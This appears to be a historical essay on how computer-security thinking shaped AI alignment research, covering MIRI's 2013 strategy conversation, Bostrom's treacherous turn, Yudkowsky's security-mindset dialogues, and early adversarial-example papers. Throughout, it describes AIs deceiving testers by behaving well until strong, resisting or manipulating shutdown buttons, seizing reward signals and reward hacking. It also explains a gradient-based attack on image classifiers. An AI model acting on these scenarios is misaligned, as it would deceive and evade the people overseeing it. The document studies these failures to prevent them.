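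The precedent shows that people can study an attack before anybody carries it out. It is weaker evidence that they can study a machine before anybody builds it, because the researchers who studied covert channels had computers to examine. MIRI's comparison with post-quantum cryptography is closer, because cryptographers design ciphers to resist large quantum computers that nobody has built yet, although they know a good deal about what such machines could calculate. MIRI acknowledged that early work on AGI might not be as productive, but thought some basic research was worth doing to find out.

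The post divided that research into two kinds. Verification work is the development of tools for checking that a complex system meets its specification. Requirements work is the study of what the specification should say, usually by building simple mathematical models of an agent and looking for gaps in them. MIRI mostly did the second, partly because few other people were doing it. The post also warned that even a formal proof about an AGI would be only strong evidence, because the assumptions behind the proof might be wrong.

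### The strategy conversation of October 2013

Three outsiders had already questioned MIRI's confidence in early theoretical work. One was Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell and had criticized MIRI, under its former name, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Muehlhauser had read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones MIRI had not clearly answered in writing. In October 2013 Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to discuss MIRI's strategy. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published the transcript the following January.

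Much of the morning's discussion was about how far to trust testing. Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees when conditions stay the same. For a barrel whose contents never change, he was happy to say that after 1,000 successful draws in a row, the chance of failure on the next draw is below 1 in 1,000. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives 1 in 1,002.) But an AI that behaves well 10,000 times in simulation and then acts in the real world is no longer drawing from the same barrel. Becoming superintelligent would change its circumstances again and might give it options it never had during testing.

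He illustrated this with the smiling faces from his dispute with Hibbard. Suppose an AI can at first produce smiles only by making people happy. After 10,000 successful trials, its programmers will believe that it wants people to be happy, and they will learn otherwise only when it can make smiling faces directly. Steinhardt and Amodei objected, much as Hibbard had, that such an AI would have to be strangely dysfunctional. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers had misunderstood the AI, which had always known the difference between happy people and smiling faces.

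He also explained why he expected an AI's values to go wrong more easily than its beliefs. An AI that comes to believe that things fall upwards will make bad predictions, which the healthy parts of the system can detect. But if somebody changes a tenth of its values, "reality doesn't bite back", in his phrase, because the change causes no failed prediction for the other nine tenths to detect.

Steinhardt doubted that builders had to design for safety from the beginning. He thought that the more technical safety research people did beforehand, the later in the process they could add the results. Karnofsky agreed with Yudkowsky that the philosophical problems were real, but found it strange to attack them with pure theory. He said people would be better placed once they had an AI they could examine and poke, and he thought the chance of solving the problem without one was close to zero. Yudkowsky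 worried that an AI would manipulate the human supervisors people relied on. He wanted to know what an ideal solution would look like before anyone settled for a practical approximation.

He did offer a problem that people could start on at once, which was to describe an AI that pursues a goal, can rewrite its own program, and has no incentive to get rid of its shutdown button. Steinhardt's first answer was a program that reads a digit every thousand instructions or so and stops if the digit is a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this check was a feature of the machine running the mind, and that the mind would build itself a new machine without the check as soon as it could.

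Steinhardt then proposed an AI that achieves as much of its goal as it can while always keeping the rule that the signal shuts it down. Yudkowsky asked what it would do if it saw a hand moving towards the button. It would block the hand with its own, because it could then keep the rule without ever receiving the signal. Steinhardt agreed, but he still thought that the hard version of the problem depended on several others and was not the right one to work on yet.

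### Whether AI researchers attack their own ideas

Security came up when the group discussed what Yudkowsky could do that academics could not. He said that people who invented theories of Friendly AI did not then try to break them, as Schneier would. Cryptographers learn to propose an algorithm and try to break it as a routine part of their training. His example of a missed failure was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. In his view, people failed to see that AIXI would kill its user to hold down its own reward button.

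He recalled that when he began working on Friendly AI, he had rejected about ten of his own theories before arriving at *Creating Friendly AI*, which he now called "horrible". He said other people had not even got through those first ten attempts.

Karnofsky replied that researchers routinely criticize their own work. He thought that if they did not do so for Friendly AI, it was probably because they did not take the subject seriously or think about it for long. Steinhardt added that his adviser often told him off for not being critical enough of his own ideas. Karnofsky suggested that a field can have the skill even when individuals lack it, because its members criticize each other. Amodei thought Yudkowsky's claim was circular. He asked for a case outside Friendly AI in which Yudkowsky had shown this ability and others had not, and Yudkowsky did not supply one. Yudkowsky did say he had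 perhaps not been unusually self-critical and had just assumed that the problem was very hard, so his early ideas could not be the answer.

If Karnofsky was right, the fault would disappear once able people took up the subject, although nobody in the room could test this. Yudkowsky's complaint was about researchers' standards, and it would apply even to an AI that nobody ever attacked. Later in the day, Muehlhauser raised a more literal security question. People could use knowledge of how to build a Friendly AI to build an unsafe one, so he wondered whether researchers could do most of the work in public or would need better information security. The ideas were what needed protecting, since there was not yet a powerful AI to steal.

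### Bostrom and the treacherous turn

At the time of the conversation, Muehlhauser was starting a reading group on a nearly complete draft of *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book, published in 2014, described a failure that testing might never reveal, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, then turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. Bostrom and MIRI both considered proposals to confine an AI, but neither expected confinement alone to make a superintelligence safe.

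In Bostrom's account, an AI with harmful goals realizes that its programmers will switch it off or change it if it reveals those goals, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. The programmers see a system that becomes more useful and reliable as it grows more intelligent, and they give it more freedom. Their experience with less capable systems, which did become safer as they improved, makes them more confident.

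Suppose the programmers think there is an even chance that their AI is friendly, and suppose a friendly AI would always pass their safety test. If an unfriendly AI would fail it nine times in ten, a pass should raise their confidence that the AI is friendly from 50 to about 91 per cent. If an unfriendly AI knows what the test is for and always passes, their confidence should stay at 50 per cent, however many times they repeat the test. In its August 2014 post, MIRI described the same danger of an AI choosing behaviour that makes it look safer to human inspectors than it is. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, MIRI warned against imagining a human motive behind such behaviour.

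Bostrom also described a turn that requires no deception at first. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy may start by being helpful because it has no other way to please him. Once it is more capable, it may find that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain works better. Yudkowsky's example of the smiles has the same structure.

The deceptive version requires an AI to become good at deception before anyone notices its goals. Amodei had offered a reason to doubt this in MIRI's 2013 conversation, suggesting that a large share of potentially world-ending AIs might first fail because they misunderstood the world. A clumsy early attempt at deception might also give an AI away. Amodei put more weight on transparency, meaning people's ability to read an AI's reasoning from its internal workings, and called it the linchpin of the disagreement. If people could see what a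 system was planning, they would not have to rely only on its good behaviour in tests. Yudkowsky expected transparency to be very hard to achieve, but said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason.

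## Yudkowsky's essays on security mindset, 2015 to 2017

By 2014 MIRI had borrowed Schneier's phrase but had published little about why building a safe AI should resemble building a secure computer. Yudkowsky took up that question between 2015 and 2017 in an article, a talk and two fictional dialogues. All four treat security as a way of reasoning that builders should use to examine their own designs.

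### The Arbital article

Arbital was a website where Yudkowsky explained alignment. Its article *AI safety mindset* starts by noting that security engineers assume they face an intelligent adversary, whereas an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, which Yudkowsky thought was a large "if". To build such an AI, its designers have to ask whether it could find an unexpected way to score higher on whatever it optimizes, which is much like looking for a hole in a cipher.

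Yudkowsky took his main example from AIXI, the reward-seeking agent he had cited in the 2013 strategy conversation. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that the agent's creators would control the reward signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Yudkowsky wrote that this would not be a malfunction, since AIXI would be doing exactly what its definition requires. He compared Hay's insight to Schneier's joke about painting SmartWater on somebody else's valuables.

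People who invent their own ciphers often fail to imagine an opponent who keeps trying. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher at college in the early 1970s and thought no government could crack it. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise. Yudkowsky thought people made a similar mistake when they proposed to control several AIs by setting them against each other and did not ask how the AIs might cooperate.

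He also explained why security is harder than ordinary engineering. A bridge designer needs one design that stays up, but a security designer needs one that defeats every attack the opponent can think of, and surviving past attacks does not prove that it will survive the next. He therefore wanted researchers to presume that every new idea, including their own, was flawed. MIRI had new researchers practice this by writing a simple program for an imaginary computer of unlimited power. MIRI asked them for one that would do something useful or, if they thought they couldn't write that, one that would destroy the world. Senior researchers then argued about what the program would really do.

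The article's longest example is a machine that guards a 20-character password. Its builder puts it in a fortress behind a door with 12 keys and proves mathematically that it answers every guess with either "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer explains that an attacker could still get the password by timing the answers. The machine compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly.

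If the password contained only lower-case letters, there would be 26²⁰ possibilities, or about 2 × 10²⁸. An attacker who can find one letter at a time needs at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses, although she must repeat each one many times to average out network delays. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the content of the answers, not their timing.

Yudkowsky believed that, with great effort, people could make it expensive for a government to read their files. He did not think they could knowingly achieve the same security against a superintelligence. He therefore thought their first defence had to be an AI that did not want to hurt them, though he accepted that a bunker might be a sensible backup. He proposed the Omni Test, in which builders ask whether their AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, they have designed the wrong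 AI, even if they expect it to remain weak.

### The cryptographic rocket probe

In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford University on 5 May, Yudkowsky (2016) compared alignment with rocketry, space probes and cryptography. Making an AI more intelligent stresses its design, as a launch stresses a rocket, and parts that worked in a clumsy robot may break. Engineers can send a space probe new software, but they lose the probe if a fault stops it from receiving updates. A failed AI might look for ways around its safeguards, as a codebreaker would. In MIRI's abridged transcript, *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky sums up his advice as treating alignment "like a cryptographic rocket probe".

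His running example was a robot that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Suppose its designers add a suspend button, and the robot scores 1 for suspending itself properly once the button has been pressed. If the robot expects a 90 per cent chance of filling the cauldron and a 99 per cent chance of suspending itself properly, it will try to get somebody to press the button, or press it itself. If suspending looks harder than filling the cauldron, it will try to keep people away from the button.

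Researchers tried adding a correction to the score for suspension, equal to the difference between the best results the robot could expect from the two tasks. In this example the correction is −0.09, which makes both tasks worth 0.9. But the mathematics showed that the robot would then behave as if nobody would ever press the button, so it would have no reason to keep the button connected. Yudkowsky described the problem as still open.

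Yudkowsky thought patches would fail in a similar way. A robot built to produce smiles might consider giving people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. A more intelligent version might then alter people's brains so that they produce more of their own opiates. He called the new plan a nearest unblocked strategy, because it is the plan closest to the old one that the patch does not forbid. He predicted that a goal with five patches would appear to work until the AI became more intelligent.

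Yudkowsky also advised researchers to state their ideas precisely enough for others to refute them. Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because it could not cope with the opponent's unpredictable moves. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, and 47 years later the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Yudkowsky thought alignment had not reached the stage that computer chess had reached in 1950, because nobody could write a program for a friendly AI even with unlimited computing power.

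### Random inputs and directed search

The first dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, appeared on 25 November 2017. In the version that MIRI published, Amber, a philanthropist, asks Coral, a security professional, why security needs to be a separate subject. Amber says that all programmers want their programs to behave properly, so they already have to prevent surprises.

Coral answers with the one-kilobyte program described earlier, in which a random input has only a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of causing a failure. A computer that had tried a billion random inputs every second since the universe began, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. The expected number of failures would be about 4 × 10⁻²²⁷⁴.

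This calculation holds only if the choice of input has nothing to do with whether the input is bad. An attacker who understands the program can find even rare bad inputs by working backwards from the failure she wants, or by using the result of each attempt to choose the next. The attacker at the fortress needed only 520 different guesses because the timing let her find each letter separately.

Amber concludes that the programmer's problem is an adversary who may be cleverer than he is. Coral calls this almost right: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." A cleverer attacker gains nothing if a program has no bad inputs, but if it has some, any search that favours their effects may find them, whether or not anybody intends harm. Yudkowsky could therefore apply the argument to an AI with no hostile intent.

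But a powerful search is dangerous only if it favours harmful results. A chess program, for example, examines enormous numbers of positions without finding a way to harm anyone. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also requires that some of the states that score best on an imperfect goal are ones the AI's designers would hate, as he had argued with the example of the smiles. He needed a further step to show that training an AI for one goal could produce an AI that pursued another.

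A commenter on Arbital had already questioned that further step. The commenter agreed that people who build a maximizer should assume it may maximize very well, but thought it much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of training might produce a malicious superintelligence, and saw no argument for treating this as a security problem. Yudkowsky replied that training for one goal usually produces something that pursues another. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, for example, but people need technical training even to understand that criterion. An advanced AI with the wrong goal might also pretend to have the right one, he argued, so fixing every known flaw would not show that the AI was safe. His reply explains why a security mindset would help if such systems appeared, but critics from deep learning later disputed how likely they were.

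### Ordinary paranoia and the password file

Coral divides the security mindset into two parts. The easier part is ordinary paranoia, in which a programmer imagines attacks, including strange ones, and blocks each of them. The harder part is protecting a system against mistakes in the programmer's own assumptions. This second part is closer to the attitude of the professional paranoid whom Yudkowsky described in 2001.

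Coral illustrates the difference with a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid might hide the file in a specially protected part of the disk. Coral doesn't like having to assume that nobody can read it, because the special code may have bugs, or an attacker may get at the disk some other way. Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check passwords, so it must store the key somewhere, and the attacker can look for that too. Coral implies that using seven keys stored in seven places wouldn't solve the problem.

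If an attacker had an independent 1 in 10 chance of finding each of seven keys, she would have only a 1 in 10 million chance of finding them all. But a bug that let her read the whole disk would expose every key. If the chance of such a bug is 1 in 10, seven keys are hardly better than one, and the extra code for hiding them may introduce the bug.

Coral would store only a one-way hash of each password, a number that nobody can feasibly turn back into the password. When a user logs in, the computer hashes the password they type and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the password file still doesn't have a password the computer will accept. Coral would also protect the disk, in case the hash proved weak. She would add salt, random characters that the computer combines with each password before hashing it, so that attackers cannot use a ready-made table of hashes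 for common passwords.

With the hash, the designer therefore no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file, but must now assume that nobody can reverse the hash. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of MIRI's dialogue, a former security consultant called daozaich pointed out another remaining assumption. Websites that store only hashes still receive the password at each login, and an attacker can capture it with a fake page or through a leak from the server's memory. Daozaich sketched a system in which the browser proves that it knows the password without sending it, and complained that cryptographers had already solved this problem but nobody used a proper solution. The comment extends Coral's reasoning, but it also suggests that better ideas do little for security if companies do not adopt them.

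Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to AI in an aside from the dialogue. He had once discussed how to stop an AI from improving itself too far overnight while nobody was watching. The other person thought such rapid progress unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that programmers should not have to guess how fast an AI might improve. He proposed that the system measure its own progress and suspend itself after a fixed amount until somebody approves the change. It would then be safe however fast it improved, provided the measurement and suspension worked.

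Yudkowsky also wanted an AI to use only methods that its operator had approved in advance, so that safety would not depend on the operator noticing a bad one and stopping it in time. More generally, he thought an AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something, because programmers who rely on such a search finding nothing are still using their own computer to look for a way to harm themselves.

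### A safety argument as a story

Coral says a system's security rests on a story about why the system is safe, and that this story should contain as few assumptions as possible. If a story depends on ten independent assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 60 per cent. With two such assumptions, it is about 90 per cent. She adds that two true assumptions are better than one false one. According to LessWrong's entry on the security mindset, each assumption should also be very certain, and making such an argument is a different skill from finding holes.

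Coral suggests writing out the story in neutral, factual statements as an exercise. She would replace "Nobody can guess the password", which only predicts that the attacker will fail, with the claims that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, or about 10¹⁵ equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. If both claims are true, an attacker has less than about a 1 in 1,100 chance of guessing a particular password.

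To support the second claim, Coral assumes that the system makes attackers wait one second between guesses on each connection, that an attack lasts less than a month, and that the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the attacker gets fewer than about 780 billion guesses. The programmer can now ask whether she believes each of these numbers.

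Yudkowsky hoped to do the same for AI, and to get beyond "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone". He sketched a safety argument for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers. Some settings of those numbers would produce an AI that worked out how to kill its programmers. The argument would be that training can reach only settings in a region Q, that every setting in Q has properties P, and that no setting with those properties produces such an AI. Yudkowsky admitted that even this was not properly reduced. The sketch shows the form he wanted a safety argument to take, but nobody could test it without knowing what Q and P were.

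Coral also wants one main defence that ought to work by itself. She says that if an amateur applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, expecting at least one to hold, an intern at the US National Security Agency would break them all in an afternoon. Arbital gives the example of the German Enigma machine, whose designers added a wheel that sent each letter back through the other wheels. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could ever be encrypted as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers.

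Coral does accept defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, as long as the extra layers do not make the system harder to understand or easier to attack. The LessWrong user niconiconi argued that redundancy could itself be a deep form of security, and gave the example of secret sharing, which splits a key among several trustees. If any four of seven trustees can unlock a secret, and an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of corrupting each, her chance of getting the secret is about 0.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if one trustee held the whole key. The trustees differ from Amber's seven keys because no single bug exposes them all.

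Some years later, Vadim Fomin posted a comment passing on a friend's correction to one of Coral's examples. Coral praises OpenBSD, a secure operating system, because its developers treat any bug that might crash it as a critical security hole. She reasons that a crash shows their beliefs about the program were false, even if nobody can yet use it to steal data. The friend, who knew the system, pointed out that OpenBSD deliberately crashes programs that break certain rules. A controlled crash of the whole system can also make it safer, because the system restarts in a newly randomized form and the attacker has to start guessing again. Coral's description of OpenBSD is therefore inaccurate, but her principle still applies to crashes that the developers did not intend.

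### Mr. Topaz and the logistic success curve

The second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), followed a day later. Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. She worries that people will trick the drones into giving away money. The company's head, Mr. Topaz, replies that of course nobody will program the drones to give money to just anyone. He plans to start thinking about security once he has a prototype and a small pilot market.

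One commenter noted that a reader could substitute an AGI laboratory for the drone company. Coral thinks the project is hopeless because Topaz imagines only how the drones will work and seems to resent questions about how they might fail. When Amber offers to find Topaz an adviser, Coral says the adviser would have to win an argument over every precaution and would soon run out of influence. For a new kind of secure operating system, Coral would want three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder.

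She also doubts that the investors could choose the right person. She borrows an argument from Paul Graham, a startup investor, that executives without good taste in design cannot tell which designers have it. Similarly, people who lack the security mindset may hire somebody who merely talks impressively about safety. As evidence, she cites the many websites that require passwords to contain capital letters and numbers. These sites reject a long phrase of random words but accept "Password1!", and customers and investors take the inconvenience as a sign of care.

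Security also takes time. Coral expects a careful project to take at least two years or 50 per cent longer than a careless one, whichever is less. A two-year project would therefore take at least three years, and a ten-year project at least twelve. She calls even this a very optimistic lower bound. She doesn't expect better tools to remove the difference, because anyone who can work carefully and fast can work faster still by leaving out the care. A commenter concluded that if several developers are racing to build AGI, and some think the winner will dominate, the first AGI is likely to be insecure.

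Amber replies that even raising the chance of success from 0 to 10 per cent would be worth a lot. Coral answers that hard work multiplies the odds of success rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1, and supposes that tactful advice could multiply his odds of success by five.

| | Before | After multiplying the odds by five | Gain |
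|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz's odds of success | 1 : 1,000,000 | 1 : 200,000 | |
| Topaz's chance of success | about 0.0001% | about 0.0005% | about 0.0004 percentage points |
| Odds for a project with a 15% chance | 15 : 85 | 75 : 85 | |
| Its chance of success | 15% | about 47% | about 32 percentage points |

The same improvement in the odds raises the second project's chance of success by about 80,000 times as much. A graph of the chance of success against the logarithm of the odds is an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. Multiplying the odds by five always moves a project the same distance to the right. This changes its chance very little on the flat part of the curve, where Topaz is, but a great deal on the steep middle part. To reach the 10 per cent that Amber hopes for, Topaz would have to multiply his odds by about 111,000.

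The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the starting odds, which Yudkowsky simply chose. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, apparently the LessWrong user John Maxwell, who had also criticized the first dialogue, asked whether Coral could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. He thought a person with a real security mindset would allow for mistakes in her own model.

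Even a little doubt makes a large difference. Suppose Coral thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she has misjudged Topaz and that his true chance of success is 15 per cent. His overall chance is then about 0.15 per cent, and multiplying his odds by five, whether or not she has misjudged him, would raise it to about 0.47 per cent. That is still low, but the gain is about 800 times the one Coral calculated, and might well justify a conversation.

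### Practitioners' accounts and tolerated fraud

In a comment on LessWrong's copy of MIRI's first dialogue, Maxwell objected that Yudkowsky treated the security mindset as something a person either has or lacks. He reported that exam scores in a computer security course he had recently taken clustered around a single peak, and said he would have expected two peaks if people either had the ability or lacked it. The exam may not have measured the talent Yudkowsky meant, but Yudkowsky had offered little evidence for his own view. In the dialogue, Coral does say that talent benefits greatly from practice, although she suspects that some people will never acquire the deeper skill.

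Maxwell also described two companies where he had worked. One suffered a serious data breach and hired expensive consultants, but never took a basic step that would have kept the same flaw from recurring. The other had a security team, but an engineer used the standard print function on a page where company rules required a safer version, a mistake that a simple search of the code would have found. Maxwell concluded that most organizations lacked even ordinary paranoia and had little incentive to acquire it, since people aren't promoted for preventing attacks. On this account, much of the insecurity that Coral blames on the scarcity of a talent comes from neglect of routine work.

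Another practitioner, commenting on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, described how a large medical-equipment company had become reasonably good at security. The company put one of its own development managers in charge, sent him to training courses and hackers' conferences, and let him hire consultants. After some years he could judge the consultants' work and recruit real experts. This counts against Coral's claim that outsiders cannot learn to recognize the skill. At a second company that tried the same thing, the security staff left because they had too little influence, much as Coral would have predicted.

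In the long comment, Maxwell offered the payments company PayPal as a counterexample. He wrote that it had succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud, although its founders had not expected fraud to be a problem. He also noted that Graham, whose argument Coral borrows, had advised startups in 2005 to leave heavy-duty security until later. If Maxwell was right, a company can start without a security plan and still learn, provided it survives its early losses and has time to improve, as PayPal did. Coral asks whether the drone company could refund its customers if it lost everything in transit in a day, and Amber says it could not. The PayPal example weakens Yudkowsky's general claim about companies more than his claim about an AI whose first serious failure might leave no chance to improve.

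Maxwell's other counterexample was Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments. Coral says designers must make everything an attacker can reach robust, along with everything that interacts with it. Maxwell replied that good isolation would let them concentrate on the small program that keeps the compartments apart. Another reader answered that Qubes had made security a main goal from the start and had security experts in charge, as Coral recommends. Maxwell agreed with that part of Coral's argument. The same reader then named Apple's iOS as the real counterexample, because it had become far more secure than the reader had expected from a company that usually put its user interface first.

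Somebody who had discussed the dialogue with Yudkowsky before publication replied to Maxwell at length. This person conceded that Yudkowsky had given little evidence that the security mindset was often untrainable, and explained that Yudkowsky had meant to state his view, not defend it in detail. They also said that the approach behind Qubes, dividing a problem up and relying on fewer trusted parts, was ordinary practice at MIRI. They did not discuss PayPal or the odds of a million to one.

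A former fraud-prevention consultant asked why, in ordinary computer security, it was a mistake for banks and shops to buy less protection than experts recommend. They lose money to fraud every year, but the losses are a small part of their costs. Another reader answered that many small holes might unexpectedly become large ones, and that other companies' lack of concern was not reassuring if they had little incentive to worry.

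Coral partly agrees with the consultant, saying that fixing bugs as they appear is often sensible when a product holds no money or valuable data and cannot injure anybody. The consultant's example goes beyond this concession, because banks handle a great deal of money and still accept some fraud. They can do so because they can measure the losses and repay them.

A commenter on Arbital made a similar argument about AI research. The commenter agreed that existing proposals for controlling AI had flaws that a security-minded person would notice, but said that some also had more immediate problems, such as making an AI 100 times as expensive to run, and that developers would probably not use such a method however secure it was. The commenter preferred to find workable methods first and examine them more strictly later, and guessed that early cryptographers would have done well to do the same.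 Yudkowsky replied on that page about the analogy with cryptography but did not address cost.

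## Machine learning researchers and adversarial framings, 2015 to 2022

While Yudkowsky was writing about the security mindset, machine learning researchers also began to publish on safety. Two influential early papers discussed attackers only briefly. Other researchers studied deliberate attacks on image classifiers and adopted an adversarial framing, which assumes that something is searching for the system's flaws. They used standards borrowed from computer security to break most of the defences they examined.

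### Security as one heading of four

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), which *AI Magazine* published in 2015, listed research that might keep AI useful and reliable. Many people, including Muehlhauser and Hibbard, commented on a draft of the article. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on it.

The article divides the technical work into four parts. Verification concerns whether the builders built the system correctly, and validity concerns whether they built the right system. Security means preventing unauthorized people from deliberately manipulating the system. Control concerns how people can correct a system already running.

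Russell and colleagues illustrate validity with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner asks it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can also empty its dirt container. Suppose it scores a point for each gram it picks up, and the floor holds 50 grams. Cleaning the floor once scores 50 points, but the robot can score 500 by dumping the dirt back out and cleaning the floor ten times in all. The program does exactly what its specification requires, so verification would not detect the problem. Muehlhauser had recommended the security mindset for catching such failures, but Russell and colleagues described this one without an attacker or the vocabulary of security.

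Their short-term security concerns were attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. For the long term, they also wanted research on "containers" for AI systems, in case the problems of validity and control remained unsolved. Containers would defend against attacks from "within" a system, an approach that treats the AI as an intruder. They suggested designing the AI and its container together, so that each design could account for the other's weaknesses. They did not know whether progress in AI would make security easier or harder overall but, much like Szabo, thought that cryptography gave some reason to expect defenders to have the advantage.

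The signatures show that many people supported this research programme as a whole, but not how many of them thought of advanced AI as a security problem, since the article also covers unemployment, privacy and the law on self-driving cars.

### Accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is entirely about accidents, which it defines as unintended harm from a machine learning system caused by a wrong objective, careless training or some other mistake in building it. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, had questioned Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013. The paper argues that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios can lead to imprecise speculation.

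Its five problems all arise for an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: it earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it covers its cameras.
- Scalable oversight: it has to learn what people want, although they have time to check only a little of its work.
- Safe exploration: it tries out mopping methods and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
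- Distributional shift: it learned to clean in a factory, and uses the same harsh chemicals in the office.

Amodei and colleagues listed security and abuse near the end of their paper, among related topics that other researchers were studying. But their account of reward hacking borrows heavily from security. It opens with an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites something else in memory. Hackers use such flaws to take over computers. An agent could use one to give itself an enormous reward, and would have no reason to regard this as cheating, because to the agent the flaw is part of how the world works.

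The paper also cites a real case that involved no hostile intent. Researchers used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would keep time, but the search produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Yudkowsky's security expert would describe this optimization pressure a year later.

Amodei and colleagues described a machine learning system as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function". They proposed using a second AI to look for situations that the first scores highly but a person would score badly. They also suggested isolating the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox, as security engineers isolate suspicious software. Developers could also plant a vulnerability that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, and stop any agent that exploited it. The researchers warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trap, avoid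 it and misbehave in a less obvious way.

In 2013 Yudkowsky had complained that people who proposed ways of making AI safe did not then try to break them. This paper repeatedly tries to break its own proposals. For example, it suggests that side effects might be limited by penalizing an agent for having too much influence over its surroundings. Empowerment, an existing measure of influence, is based on how much information an agent's actions can convey to its environment. But a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes offers only two choices, so it counts as one bit of influence. The penalty might even lead the agent to destroy a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

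Other researchers took up the list of accidents. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applied all five problems to programs that evolve by selection, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper containing the list a landmark. These citations suggest that the list was useful, but they do not show what share of the field preferred to think about accidents rather than attackers.

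### How adversarial examples arise

Meanwhile, researchers had found that image classifiers could fail in a way that resembled an attack. An adversarial example is an input altered or chosen to make a trained model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed how to make one in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture that a neural network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and used a program to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. They altered photographs of various things so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, yet one well-known network classified them all as ostriches.

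Random changes were far less effective than changes chosen by search. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51 per cent right. With chosen changes about a sixteenth as large, it got none right. The researchers described adversarial examples as lying in pockets that random sampling would rarely find. Yudkowsky made the same argument in his dialogue four years later.

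The changes also worked on networks other than the one they were made for. In one test, examples made for one network fooled a smaller one 20.3 per cent of the time, while somewhat larger amounts of random noise never fooled it. Some examples worked on networks trained on entirely different pictures. An attacker might therefore make examples with her own network and use them to fool somebody else's.

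Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples have a simpler cause than people had supposed. Many models largely multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, so many tiny changes can combine into a large one. If there are *n* inputs, the weights have an average size of *m*, and an attacker changes each input by ε in the most damaging direction, the total moves by ε × *m* × *n*. With enough pixels in a picture, the total can move by any amount, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

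Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of 150,000 inputs, about the number of colour values in a picture 224 pixels square, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each input by 0.001 in a random direction typically moves the sum by only about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel out. Raising every input with a positive weight by 0.001 and lowering every input with a negative weight by the same amount moves the sum by 15, nearly 400 times as far.

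Neural networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought they behaved enough like sums for the same trick to work. Their method, the fast gradient sign method, calculates the change to the picture as

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J measures the network's error on a picture x with the correct label y, and θ stands for the numbers the network has learned. The gradient, ∇ₓ J, shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the error. The method uses only this direction, shifting every pixel by the same small amount, ε, to increase the error. People could still easily read handwritten digits altered this way, but one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

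They then tried adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs chosen because they make it fail. They gave equal weight to ordinary digits and to digits altered to fool the current version of the network. Its error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9 per cent. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2 or 90.4 per cent of the altered digits, depending on the kind of noise. Researchers later adapted adversarial training to alignment.

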